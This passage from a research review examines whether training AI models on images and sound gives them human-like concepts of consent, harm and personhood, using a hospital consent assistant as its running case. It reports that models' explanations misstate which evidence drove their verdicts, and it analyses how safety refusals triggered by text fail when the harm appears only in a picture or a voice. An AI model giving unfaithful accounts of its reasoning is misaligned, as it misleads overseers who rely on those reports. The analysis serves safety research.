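The study includes two pairs of Qwen models, each with one model that takes only text and one that also takes images. The table gives their correlations with people.

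| Task | 4B, text only | 4B, with vision | 8B, text only | 8B, with vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, first set of words | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Listing, second set of abstract words | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Rating | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The model with vision did worse in all six comparisons, though sometimes by very little. Chlapanis and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because the two models in a pair may also differ in training data, objectives and later training.

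The ratings of the larger pair give another reason for caution, because nearly all of the difference comes from the five sensory dimensions, on which the text-only model scored 0.81 and the model with vision 0.30. The two scored almost the same on emotion, morality and the other inner dimensions, at 0.72 and 0.69. The model with vision more likely used the rating scale badly than lost its knowledge of which words go with colours and shapes by learning from pictures. GPT-4o-mini seems to have had the same problem with the scale before Wu and colleagues trained it on human ratings. The pairs are therefore decent evidence that adding images doesn't automatically help models with abstract words, but weak evidence that it makes them worse.

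### Consent

On the standard philosophical account, a patient's consent to an operation depends on her giving it knowingly, competently and freely, and on her having the authority to give it. Adults normally have that authority over their own bodies, and parents have it for small children. Sitting next to his mother and nodding doesn't give a son the authority to consent for her.

The condition about knowledge has two parts. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum distinguish what the person seeking consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. For example, a doctor can disclose every risk and the patient may still understand none of them.

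Ordinary people apply some of these conditions much more strictly than others. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers reported experiments on more than two dozen cases in which one person deceives another into agreeing to something. In one case, Marvin would refuse elective ankle surgery if he had to pay for it, but he agrees after his doctor lies that his insurance will cover it. The standard account, and the law in most such cases, treats this consent as invalid. But 97 people rated how far Marvin had consented, from 0 to 100, and their average rating was 67 and their most common answer 100. People did think that threats and drunkenness undermined consent.

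People's judgements of consent seem to depend on more than whether someone wholeheartedly wants something at the time. Sommers asked participants about a woman who willingly goes to bed with a man she takes for her boyfriend, but who is really his twin brother. They rated her consent at only 26 on average, compared with 79 for a woman whose partner had lied about being married. Enthusiasm often shows on video, which would help a system that learns from it, but both women were willing at the time, so recordings of their behaviour could look much the same.

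Sommers argues that when people judge whether someone who was lied to has consented, they care whether the lie changes what the act *is*. She invented cases to separate this from how much the lie matters to the victim. In one, a man wants to buy something only to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item away. The shop assistant lies about the points in one version and about what the item is in the other. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to him, yet they judged that he consented more in that version.

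Calling some features of an act "essential" explains little unless one can identify them without asking about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for a way to do this in how people describe actions. A test of whether someone did one thing "by" doing another predicted judgements of consent, but a test of what someone was "basically doing" did not. The concept of consent thus seems to depend on how people divide an action into parts, which is easier to find in their sentences than in a video of the same events.

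### Learning the pattern from text

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) gave eight AI models a written version of the shopping case. Each model answered as 202 invented people with different backgrounds, each randomly assigned to one kind of lie. Every answer came from a new session, so the model couldn't compare the two versions and adjust its answers. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

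| Question and kind of lie | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Was there consent? Lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Was there consent? Lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| How much did it matter to him? Lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much did it matter to him? Lie about the item | 5.46 | 5.00 |

On average, the models reproduced both parts of the human pattern. Seven of the eight attributed more consent when the lie was about the points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear difference. Arbel also ran the test without the invented people, and again seven of the eight shifted in the same direction as humans.

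Five of the models accept images as well as text: GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4-Fast and Mistral Medium. DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 take only text. A later version of Kimi, K2.5, also accepts images. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, it came from training the K2 base model further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. When the models answered as invented people, all three text-only models attributed more consent to the case about the points. A model evidently doesn't need image input to learn this part of the human concept.

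It may, however, have learned it from Sommers. Her article is freely available online, prints the cases in full, and appeared about five years before Arbel's experiment. Arbel admits that models may have been trained on the studies. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing its answers, but not from repeating the article's conclusion. The models can't simply have reproduced the published averages, since their ratings of consent were far too low for that. New cases with the same structure, written after the models were trained, would be a much better test and would take little effort to write.

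The models' low ratings also reflect a substantive disagreement with people. After the lie about the points, people on average leaned towards saying that there was consent, while the models leaned clearly against it. The kind of lie moved people's ratings by 1.04 points and the models' by only 0.35. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent where there has been deception. If so, the models arrange cases somewhat as people do but draw the line between consent and its absence in a different place.

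It isn't obvious that they should move it. A hospital assistant with the ordinary concept of consent would probably accept Marvin's agreement, and the hospital could then face a claim for battery. Arbel also gave the models a case about a hidden $2.99 fee that lay people and people from elite law schools had already judged. Lay people saw more consent to the fee than the law school group did, and the models' average fell about midway between the two. "Closer to human concepts" is therefore ambiguous here, because most people's concept of consent and the law's give different answers.

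### What a recording adds about consent

The next table applies this to the recorded consultation. The examples are invented.

| Condition | What video or sound could add to the notes | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the doctor said and how fast, and which questions the patient asked | She nods politely without having understood |
| Freedom | Long pauses, a shaking voice, a relative who answers for her | Her family put pressure on her at home, or she is just afraid of needles |
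| Competence | Confusion, drowsiness, answers that don't fit the questions | A stroke has slurred her speech but not affected her reasoning |
| Authority | Very little | A man who behaves like her husband has no legal right to decide for her |

Sound probably adds more than pictures do, because consultations consist mostly of talk, and tone can show that a modest yes is a reluctant one. Text is still the better source on deception and on authority, which depends on documents and family relationships. The insurance policy would reveal the lie about the insurance, but nothing in Marvin's behaviour or his doctor's would.

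Being able to act would help an assistant check the conditions for consent that the recording leaves in doubt. It could ask the patient to explain the operation in her own words, which would give it direct evidence of what she understands. Training on such exchanges might teach a model which signs to follow up, provided the data record what the patient actually understood.

### Harm

On a common definition, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. If W₁ is how well her life goes with the event and W₀ is how well it would have gone otherwise, then

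harm = W₀ − W₁,

and a negative result means that the event benefited her. This is the counterfactual definition of harm, because W₀ describes something that didn't happen. The table applies it to three invented cases, with well-being on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Case | W₁ | W₀ | Harm | Visible distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child cries at a vaccination that prevents a serious illness | 88 | 80 | −8 | Yes |
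| A nurse gives a sleeping patient the wrong drug, which damages her kidneys | 60 | 85 | 25 | No |
| The same, but another nurse would have made the same mistake a minute later | 60 | 60 | 0 | No |

A camera in the room would record the child's distress but not the kidney damage, so a model that learned the concept of harm from faces and cries would count the child's case as harm and the kidney case as harmless.

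The third case is a standard objection to the definition. The patient's kidneys are just as damaged as before, and the first nurse damaged them, yet the formula gives zero because of what her colleague would have done. Philosophers call this preemption. One response is to compare the patient's condition with how she was before the drug, but that fails when a doctor withholds a treatment and a sick patient stays sick. Another is to drop the comparison. Elizabeth Harman argued in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or early death, is enough for harm, even if she would have been no better off otherwise. On her view, the first nurse harms the patient, and whoever vaccinates the child also harms the child, though the benefit justifies it.

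How much perception can contribute depends on which definition of harm is right. Cameras, microphones and medical scanners can often record signs of pain, wounds and disease, so a model could learn much of Harman's concept from such data. For the counterfactual concept, the same data supply only W₁, and the model has to work out W₀ from what it knows about causes.

Experiments help with this only up to a point. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with some disease survive without treatment. Drug A saves 20 of the other 40 and hurts nobody. Drug B saves 30 of the 40, but causes a fatal allergic reaction in 10 of the 60 who would have survived anyway. In a trial, 80 of every 100 patients survive on either drug, so the trial shows no difference between them, even though only drug B kills patients who would have lived without it.

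Richens, Beard and Thompson discuss such cases in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022) and prove that a definition of harm based only on what actually happened will sometimes fail to identify harmful actions. An agent that learned to maximise survival, even from its own experiments, would have no reason to prefer drug A.

Perception could break the tie here by revealing a mechanism. If ten patients developed a rash and stopped breathing within minutes of taking drug B, a nurse who saw it would conclude that the drug had killed them. A table of survival rates would omit these symptoms, and a brief written record might too. Images and video are therefore more useful for learning about harm when they show how an injury happened than when they show only that somebody is hurt or upset.

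Jindal and colleagues' results on physical danger fit this division, since the models were better at naming injuries than at judging how an action would change the risk. Naming an injury mostly requires knowing what injuries of that kind look like and where they occur, while judging an action requires comparing two courses of events, at most one of which will happen.

Visual data could also distort a model's sense of which harms are common or serious. Falls, burns and fights are easier to film than debt, humiliation or a missed diagnosis. Surgery looks violent, and an overdose can look like sleep. Text covers the invisible harms better, since people write at length about being cheated or abandoned, and often describe what they think would have happened otherwise.

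Some wrongs involve no harm on either definition. Sommers notes that the law has long treated surgery without consent as battery, even when it leaves the patient better off. A system that checked an accurate recording of the patient's cheerful recovery for injury and distress would find nothing wrong.

### Person as a kind of mind

Psychologists study how people judge which things have minds, which they call mind perception. In an influential account by Gray and colleagues, these judgements have two dimensions. Agency is about making plans and carrying them out, while experience is about having sensations and feelings, such as pain. People see adult humans as having a lot of both. In the original survey, people gave a robot moderate agency but about as much experience as a dead person.

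Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, extended this to 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each of 975 Americans saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 of these 26, and answered questions such as how far each could feel pain or work towards goals. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. A robot dog called Jennie scored highest among the AI systems on experience, but far below an ant.

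People tend to hold things with more agency morally responsible for what they do, and to think it worse to mistreat things with more experience. Ladak and colleagues found that both links held only loosely among AI systems. People rated Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, highest of the AI systems in agency but fairly low in moral responsibility. They rated a self-driving Tesla highest in responsibility, similar to a chimpanzee, perhaps because people can easily imagine it killing someone.

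Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead of two, so a model could resemble people's judgements under one of these accounts but not another. Ladak and colleagues' questions fitted the division into agency, experience and their moral counterparts better than the simpler alternatives they tried. But they asked only two questions about each, which is too few to settle how many dimensions there are.

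Pictures and sound carry many of the cues people use to judge whether something has a mind. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment on 11 design features of AI systems, in which the expression of emotion was among the strongest predictors of moral concern. A model trained on video and on people's reactions to it would probably learn these cues. It could then predict quite well what people regard as having a mind, but it would also learn their mistakes, such as attributing pain to a whimpering robot dog that may feel nothing, or overlooking pain in a patient who is awake but paralysed by a drug.

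Acting can help when watching isn't enough. A nurse who asks a motionless patient to squeeze her hand may learn more in five seconds than she would from a day of video. If the patient squeezes, she is aware, but she may still be aware if she doesn't.

### Person as a moral status

Even perfect knowledge of minds might not determine who counts as a person. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Daniel Dennett distinguished being a person in roughly the sense of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent from being a person in the sense of someone with rights and responsibilities. He asked whether the two coincide, and philosophers still disagree.

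People who treat "person" as descriptive think that we can find out whether something is a person by investigating its capacities. An uncomfortable consequence is that newborn babies and patients with advanced dementia may not count as persons, because they lack some of the capacities on most lists. People who treat "person" as a moral status can include them without investigating their capacities, because they use the word to say how others must treat someone. But they need another explanation of why babies have this status and chickens, which can do more, do not. In law, corporations are also persons for some purposes, although nobody thinks they feel pain.

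How the dispute is resolved determines what kind of data could help a model learn the concept. If "person" describes a set of capacities, images, sound and interaction can provide evidence about them. If it names a moral status, the same data can show what a patient is like but not what anybody owes her. A model would have to learn what she is owed from what people say, write and do about it, including laws, arguments and apologies.

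Hospitals need the moral sense of "person". A patient under anaesthetic temporarily has hardly any agency or experience, and on video she might be hard to tell from a training dummy. Staff still have to keep her covered, do only what she agreed to and refrain from joking about her. Text states these duties often and clearly. Video of good nurses could show them in practice, for example when a nurse tells an unconscious patient before moving her arm. But a model would learn the opposite just as readily from video of careless staff.

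### Who looks like a person to a model

Training on captioned images has produced a more specific distortion. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan tested whether CLIP matched photographs of people to the label "a photo of a person" or to labels that also named a race or ethnicity. CLIP matched the plain "person" label to 47.9% of the White people, but to no more than 5% of the people in any other group, including Black, Indian and East Asian people. When the alternatives named a gender instead, CLIP ranked the plain label higher for 26.7% of the men and 15.2% of the women.

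This doesn't mean that CLIP represented Black people as something other than persons, since a label such as "a Black person" also describes a person. The most likely cause is that many English-speaking caption writers mention ethnicity mainly when the subject isn't White, and CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption. The distortion would then come from the words at least as much as from the pictures. Even so, a program that searched for people by comparing pictures with the word "person", for example, might rank some groups lower than others.

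In 2023, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan reported a related pattern in an image generator. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a person", the results most resembled its pictures of men and of people from Europe and North America. They measured the resemblance with CLIP, which has distortions of its own, but also checked the pictures by eye.

These studies tested systems released in 2021 and 2022. They show that learning from captioned images can tie "person" more closely to some groups than to others, but we can't infer from them how common the problem is in the leading models of 2026. Newer models learned from different data, and their developers have also trained them on how to treat people.

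A concept of a person learned from text can also be biased towards men. In 2022, April Bailey, Adina Williams and Andrei Cimpian analysed word representations learned from more than 630 billion words of internet text, and found that words for people in general were closer in meaning to words for men than to words for women. Images add a further risk because they reveal details that a written note can leave out. A note that says "the patient asked two questions about the anaesthetic" need not mention her skin colour, age or clothes, but a video shows all three whether or not they are relevant.

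The hospital could test its assistant for this by keeping the words of a consultation the same and changing only who appears to speak them. If the assistant rated one patient less competent than another who said the same things, its rating would depend on something in the picture that has no bearing on consent.

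## Whether a moral judgement stays the same when the case is shown

Suppose the hospital's assistant reads that a patient waited ten seconds, looked at her son and said "I suppose so", and it judges her consent doubtful. It should reach the same verdict if it then sees and hears a recording of the same events. A model with a single concept of consent, or of harm, should change its verdict between media only if the new medium adds or removes a relevant fact.

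Researchers can use this to test whether a model applies the same moral concepts to what it reads and what it perceives. But a changed verdict can have several causes. The model may miss the pause in the recording, which is a failure of perception. It may detect the pause but apply a different standard to what it sees than to what it reads, which is a failure of concept. Or it may interpret both versions the same way but have safety training that takes effect only when the worrying detail is in words. A better vision encoder would help with the first problem but probably not with the last.

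An assistant can give the same moral judgement in every medium and still be wrong. If it counts every signature as consent, for example, it will make the same mistake whether the case is described or shown.

### One dilemma in three forms

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 84,240 moral dilemmas that can be presented in different media. The dilemmas are based on Moral Foundations Theory, which groups moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In each one, the model answers yes or no to a proposed action, such as sacrificing some people to save others. A program varies one detail at a time, such as who the people are or whether the decision-maker benefits.

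Six models received the dilemmas in three forms:

- Text: a short written description.
- Caption: the model describes a picture of the dilemma and copies out the words in it, then decides from its own description and copy.
- Image: the model decides directly from the picture, which shows the scene in the style of a video game and includes the written description.

Comparing text with captions shows the effect of the extra detail in the picture, and comparing captions with images shows the effect of deciding from the picture itself. All the models could copy the words with more than 95% accuracy, so illegible text can't explain the results.

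One set of dilemmas ranged from saving one person for every ten killed to saving ten for every one killed. When Llama 3.2 90B read the dilemmas as text, its probability of choosing to act rose from about 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. When it saw them as images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a model with little safety training, rarely acted when it read the dilemmas (about 0.1) but nearly always acted when it saw them, even when acting would kill ten people to save one. Captions mostly gave the same results as text.

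Pictures also weakened other distinctions. The table shows how two features of a dilemma changed the log odds of acting. A negative number means the feature made the model less willing to act. For example, −0.42 multiplies the odds of acting by about 0.66.

| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B: the harm is a means to saving others, not a side effect | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
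| LLaVA-v1.6-34B: the decision-maker benefits | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

In text, the models strongly preferred saving humans over animals, and civilians over criminals. With images, these preferences nearly vanished. Losing some preferences may not be a bad thing, since the models had also favoured women over men and the poor over the rich. But nearly everyone would save a person before an animal, so losing that preference makes the models' judgements less like human ones.

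Yang and colleagues also conclude that images amplify demographic bias. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the characters' attributes accounted for 58% of the total influence on its decisions with captions and 95% with images. These are shares of a total, so they don't show that the bias itself grew. If the influence of the attributes fell from 58 units to 38 while all other influences fell from 42 to 2, the attributes' share would still rise to 95%.

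The comparison between captions and images also has a weakness, because the model writes out the dilemma before answering in the caption condition but has to answer yes or no at once in the image condition. Skipping that step may explain some of the difference. Having the model copy out the words with the picture still in view, then answer, would separate the effect of the image from the effect of writing out the dilemma.

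The problem may also shrink as models improve. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across media than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the number of lives fairly consistently in all three forms. All six models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Would people change their verdicts too?

Pictures affect people's moral judgements as well. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) note in *MoralCLIP* that an image can evoke an intuitive moral response almost instantly, while text usually takes more effort to interpret. If people also pay less attention to numbers when they see a dilemma than when they read it, a model that does the same is inconsistent but human-like.

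Yang and colleagues compare the models with psychological theory, not with people who judged the same dilemmas. They draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and suggest that images push models towards something like intuitive thinking. This fits the lost sensitivity to numbers, because weighing lives against each other takes deliberation, but it doesn't fit the other results. According to the same theory, emotional reactions make people more reluctant to harm one person as a means of saving others, yet images made Llama less reluctant and made LLaVA act almost every time.

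Researchers could easily collect a human baseline by randomly assigning people to read the dilemmas or see them as images, then comparing the difference between the two groups with the change in the models. Llama's probability of acting varied by 0.5 in text and by 0.05 with images, so its range shrank by 90%. If people's range shrank by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, most of Llama's change would still need another explanation.

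A second baseline is how much verdicts change within one medium. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to moral questions that had a clear answer. Negative text lowered the models' probability of choosing the moral action by 5–15%, and even neutral text lowered it by 2–8%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 vision-language models with misleading changes that left the moral facts the same. On average, about 40% of verdicts flipped, and changing the words flipped more of them than changing the picture. This doesn't show that words matter more than pictures, because the textual changes may have been stronger. The same general instability could explain a shift of a few percentage points between text and images, but LLaVA's jump from 0.1 to nearly 1 is too large to be explained that way.

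### Judging an action in its setting

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, compared models with people who had seen the same pictures. They collected 8,444 computer-generated pictures and 21,977 written actions, with several actions for many of the pictures. Three people from the United States or Britain rated how acceptable each action was in its setting, from 1 to 5. The raters also reported whether their judgement rested on the words (18% of actions), the picture (47%) or both (35%).

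In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. People rated the action as neutral. It sounds risky, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. Another action for the same picture is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, which people condemned on the words alone.

Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1 on NDCG, a common measure of ranking quality. But even a poor ranking can score high on this measure. Its simplest version divides each rating by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the ideal order. Three actions rated 5, 4 and 3 would score 0.89 even in exactly the reverse order.

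Park and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models gave the higher rating to the action people preferred, using pairs of actions for the same picture whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. The models were right in 53% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One person's ratings agreed with the other two people's in 72%. The best model covered only a little over half the distance from guessing to human performance. Leaving out the actions that people disagreed about most didn't close the gap.

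The table shows the models' accuracy according to what people's judgements of the two actions rested on.

| What the two judgements rested on | Range of model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words and words | 0.56–0.69 |
| Picture and picture | 0.54–0.60 |
| Both and both | 0.54–0.62 |
| Words and both | 0.58–0.70 |
| Words and picture | 0.46–0.54 |
| Picture and both | 0.40–0.53 |

Models did worst when one action depended on the picture alone and the other didn't. They seem to have trouble distinguishing pictures that determine the judgement on their own from pictures that only modify what the words convey. But they were also far from perfect when people had needed only the words, which ought to be easy for a language model, so some of the disagreement probably has little to do with using visual evidence. Testing the models on those actions without the pictures would show whether the pictures interfere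 or the models' judgements differ from these raters' anyway. The figures for the three proprietary models are also imprecise. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy on pairs that depended only on words could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.74.

The models' explanations were misleading about how they used the pictures. Another AI model read each explanation and judged which evidence the verdict depended on. For actions that people had judged at least partly from the picture, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations relied on the words alone or on nothing specific, though many of them described the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, but it almost never invented visual details. These rates are approximate, since the judging model agreed with human checkers on 71.5% of a sample.

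Park and colleagues also replaced the picture with a plain grey patch. When an explanation had appeared to depend on the picture, the rating changed by a point or more in only 31% to 44% of cases. The hospital's assistant could similarly write that the patient glanced anxiously at her son, but clear her because she had signed. A doctor who read the explanation would wrongly assume that the glance had affected the decision.

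### Harm that appears only in combination

Words and a picture that are harmless alone can be harmful together. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of banknotes coming out of a machine, captioned "look like a million bucks". The caption is a common compliment and the machine could be an ordinary cash counter, but together they suggest counterfeiting.

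Their benchmark, MuPHI, contains 659 harmful combinations of this kind and 971 harmless ones, many of which use the same picture with different words. Recognising the harm takes no knowledge of politics or popular culture, so a lack of such knowledge can't explain a model's failure. The table gives scores on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Direct answer | Answer after describing picture and words separately |
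|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 67.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 |

Describing the parts first gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B no new information, yet its score rose by 28 points. It must already have had most of the perception and knowledge it needed. Saha and colleagues found that at least 87.5% of the open models' explanations described the picture and the words adequately, but only 52% to 76% identified why the combination was harmful.

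Failure to combine the parts only partly explains the errors, though. The open models also tended to call harmless combinations harmful, and describing the parts first reduced this tendency. GPT-5.5 didn't have it, which may be why describing the parts first didn't help there.

Pairs that share a picture are a stricter test, because a model has to change its answer when the words change the meaning. No model tested this way got both halves right in more than 35% of the 457 pairs. Judging consent also depends on taking the words and the picture together. "I suppose so" is harmless in a transcript, and so is a picture of a son nodding, but together they may show that the son made the decision.

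### What pictures add to moral judgement

Pictures contain morally useful information that models can learn to use. In an early demonstration, *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a program to recognise descriptions of immoral acts. They encoded the descriptions with CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in the same space, so they could then apply the program to pictures. Its verdicts were fairly consistent with people's, even though it had not been trained on any moral labels for pictures. This suggests that a moral distinction learned from text can carry over to pictures, at least for fairly obvious immorality.

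In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) tried to predict how people would morally judge natural images. Models that used only text fell short, and models that combined language with vision did better. This would make sense if captions leave out details that affect people's judgements, such as an expression or how close two people are standing. The result shows that the pictures carry extra information about people's moral reactions, but not that training on pictures improves a model's concept of harm when it later has only text.

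Condez and colleagues tested whether a model learns moral similarities from pictures and captions alone or needs people to point them out. They started with 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated for the five moral foundations. A classifier trained on these ratings then labelled other pictures, bringing the training set to 15,000 examples. For each foundation, the label records whether the picture shows a virtue, a vice or neither.

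MoralCLIP adds a second aim to CLIP's usual training, so that the total error to reduce is

(1 − λ) · L_CLIP + λ · L_moral,

where λ sets the weight of the moral part. L_moral is small when the similarity of a picture and a text matches the overlap of their moral labels. If A and B are the two sets of labels, the target similarity is

2 · |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1.

Suppose a picture shows care and loyalty, and a text describes only care. They share one label out of two, so the target is 0. Identical labels give 1, and no shared labels give −1. A picture of someone feeding a stray dog can therefore end up close to a sentence about nursing a sick grandfather, even though the scenes are different.

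For comparison, Condez and colleagues also trained CLIP on the same pictures and captions without the labels. They conclude that explicit moral supervision improves how the model organises the moral content of both pictures and text. Training vision models on human judgements of how similar objects are likewise made them more human-like. But the moral labels identify broad themes, so a picture of a nurse leaning over a patient may count as care whether or not the patient agreed to what the nurse is doing.

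### The same words in a different voice

Speech allows a particularly clean test because the voice can change while every word stays the same. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in English and Chinese with models that listen and reply. In one task, an adult or a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. In others, an angry person asks about using a freshly sharpened knife, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. The words are harmless in each case, but the voice should change the answer. The researchers reminded every model that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter.

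They also asked each model directly about the voice, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult, and tested it with the same information in writing. These checks help show where a failure occurs.

| Information in writing | Direct question about the voice | Spoken request | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | Wrong answer | Bad response | Perception |
| Bad response | Right answer | Bad response | Concept, or training in how to respond |
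| Good response | Right answer | Bad response | Link between hearing and responding |

Leading models often fell into the last group. They could usually tell that the speaker was a child, and they responded suitably to a note stating this, but they still answered the child as if an adult had asked. Wang and colleagues call this the "speech grounding gap". They also cite a study in which models' early layers encoded tone of voice, but the middle layers, which concentrate on the words, progressively suppressed it.

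To help explain the last group, researchers could also play the recording and ask the model whether it would be safe to give this speaker the instructions. If the answer were no, the model's concept of a dangerous situation would extend to audio, and the fault would probably lie in its safety training. If the answer were yes, the model would seem to apply the concept only to written descriptions.

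A voice can also change a verdict when it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues had two equally qualified job applicants speak identical words in voices that differed in traits such as gender or accent. Models were less fair when they heard these differences than when they read about them. In the hospital, an assistant might ignore the hesitation in a patient's voice and still judge her less favourably for her accent.

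*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied three audio models that rate the safety of spoken conversations. When one turn of a conversation was replaced with synthetic speech, all three gave slightly but consistently higher safety scores. Tests that rely on synthetic voices therefore need checking against human recordings, as Wang and colleagues did for their main results.

### What goes wrong with pictures

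Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for pictures. In a pilot test, 98.3% of answers were safe when the words stated the danger, but only 53.3% were safe when the picture showed it. They then read 200 unsafe answers by Qwen3-VL-8B to see what went wrong.

In 37% of these answers, the model seemed to overlook the danger. For example, when asked how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation, it gave tips on clear speaking and didn't mention that the woman in the picture was holding a gun. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but didn't treat it as a reason for caution. Failure to perceive the danger therefore explains at most about a third of the failures in this sample. The true share may be lower, because a model can detect a gun without mentioning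 it. Direct questions like those used for speech would help settle this.

The remaining failures could come from either the concept or the safety training. Xiao and colleagues examined the internal states of two models as they processed pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same picture and the same underlying intention, but only one was openly harmful in its wording. Within each pair, the internal states were similar in general content but differed sharply in their tendency towards refusal. This points to safety training, since the models seem to have represented much the same situation both times. But the researchers measured general content along only one direction, so they could have missed differences in how the models understood the two requests.

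Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied the mechanisms behind refusal in ten vision-language models. When the text of a request was harmful, a tiny part of the network accounted for much of the model's refusal. The models represented harm in pictures much more diffusely, and the study found no equally compact mechanism for it. Whether a model refused depended mainly on the words.

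Four of the ten models were natively multimodal, and they showed the same pattern. Learning from words and pictures together apparently doesn't by itself give a network a single mechanism for both, though the developers of these models may have done most of their safety training with text. One could test whether that explains the pattern by training copies of one model with different proportions of pictures in the safety training.

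A burn, a fall and a loaded gun look nothing alike, while a written request often names the harm in a word or two. A model might therefore need many features to recognise harm in pictures and still group the cases as people do, so a diffuse representation isn't necessarily a poor one. Li and colleagues studied what makes models refuse, so their results are better evidence about safety training than about the concept of harm.

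### Moving pictures closer to words

If safety training mostly takes effect through text, making a model's representations of pictures more like its representations of words might extend that training to pictures. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, using models that attach a vision encoder to an already trained language model. The "modality gap" is the distance between picture and word representations inside one model, unlike the neighbour scores, which compare separately trained models. In one version of LLaVA, the distances between pictures and words were more than 30 times the distances between words.

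Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 for the gap after the earlier pretraining stage. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because with only five models a correlation has to exceed about 0.88.

The experiment that followed is better evidence. During pretraining, the researchers added a penalty for the average squared distance between the parts of a picture, v₁ to vₘ, and the words of its caption, t₁ to tₙ:

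L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖².

This reduced the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% and left the model's general performance intact. The training included no examples of harmful requests or refusals, so the improvement must have come from safety training that the language model already had. The wording of the test requests was itself harmful, so the model could refuse them without recognising harm in the picture. At least some failures with images are therefore failures of safety training rather than of perception or the concept.

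Yang, Stice and colleagues describe the penalty as a fine-grained matching of pictures and words, but the formula doesn't support that. If t̄ is the average of the caption's word representations, the penalty equals

(1/m) Σₐ ‖vₐ − t̄‖² + a constant,

because the word representations stay fixed at this stage. The penalty therefore pulls every part of the picture towards the same point, and nothing in it matches the gun in a photograph to the word "gun". The model's ordinary training on captions has to do that. Pictures probably became safer because they looked more like text in general, so that the existing safeguards applied to them.

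This could be a drawback in the hospital case, because a caption such as "patient signing form" would pull the patient's face, her son's nod and the pen towards the same average. The researchers checked that their models could still answer questions about pictures, reason about them and describe them, but those tests don't show whether a model would still detect a patient's hesitation.

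## From recognising a concept to acting on it

Suppose the hospital's assistant has a human-like concept of consent. It notices the long pause in the recording and places the patient closer to those who refused than to those who readily agreed, as most nurses would. The hospital still has to make the assistant use that concept when it books operations. A human-like concept should make this easier, because the assistant should need fewer corrections to learn what the hospital wants. Whether that is enough depends on how widely the assistant searches for plans, what its training has led it to pursue, whose concept it learned, and how it handles cases that nobody has judged before.

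### Learning values from fewer examples

A nurse takes 10 points from the assistant for clearing Beth, the patient who paused before signing. A simple learner with no other information expects the score for clearing another patient to be −10 times that patient's similarity to Beth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Carol signed only after her son nodded. If her similarity to Beth is 0.8 in the assistant's representation, the assistant expects −8 and holds back. If the similarity is 0.1, the assistant expects only −1 and may need a second penalty before it learns to hold back.

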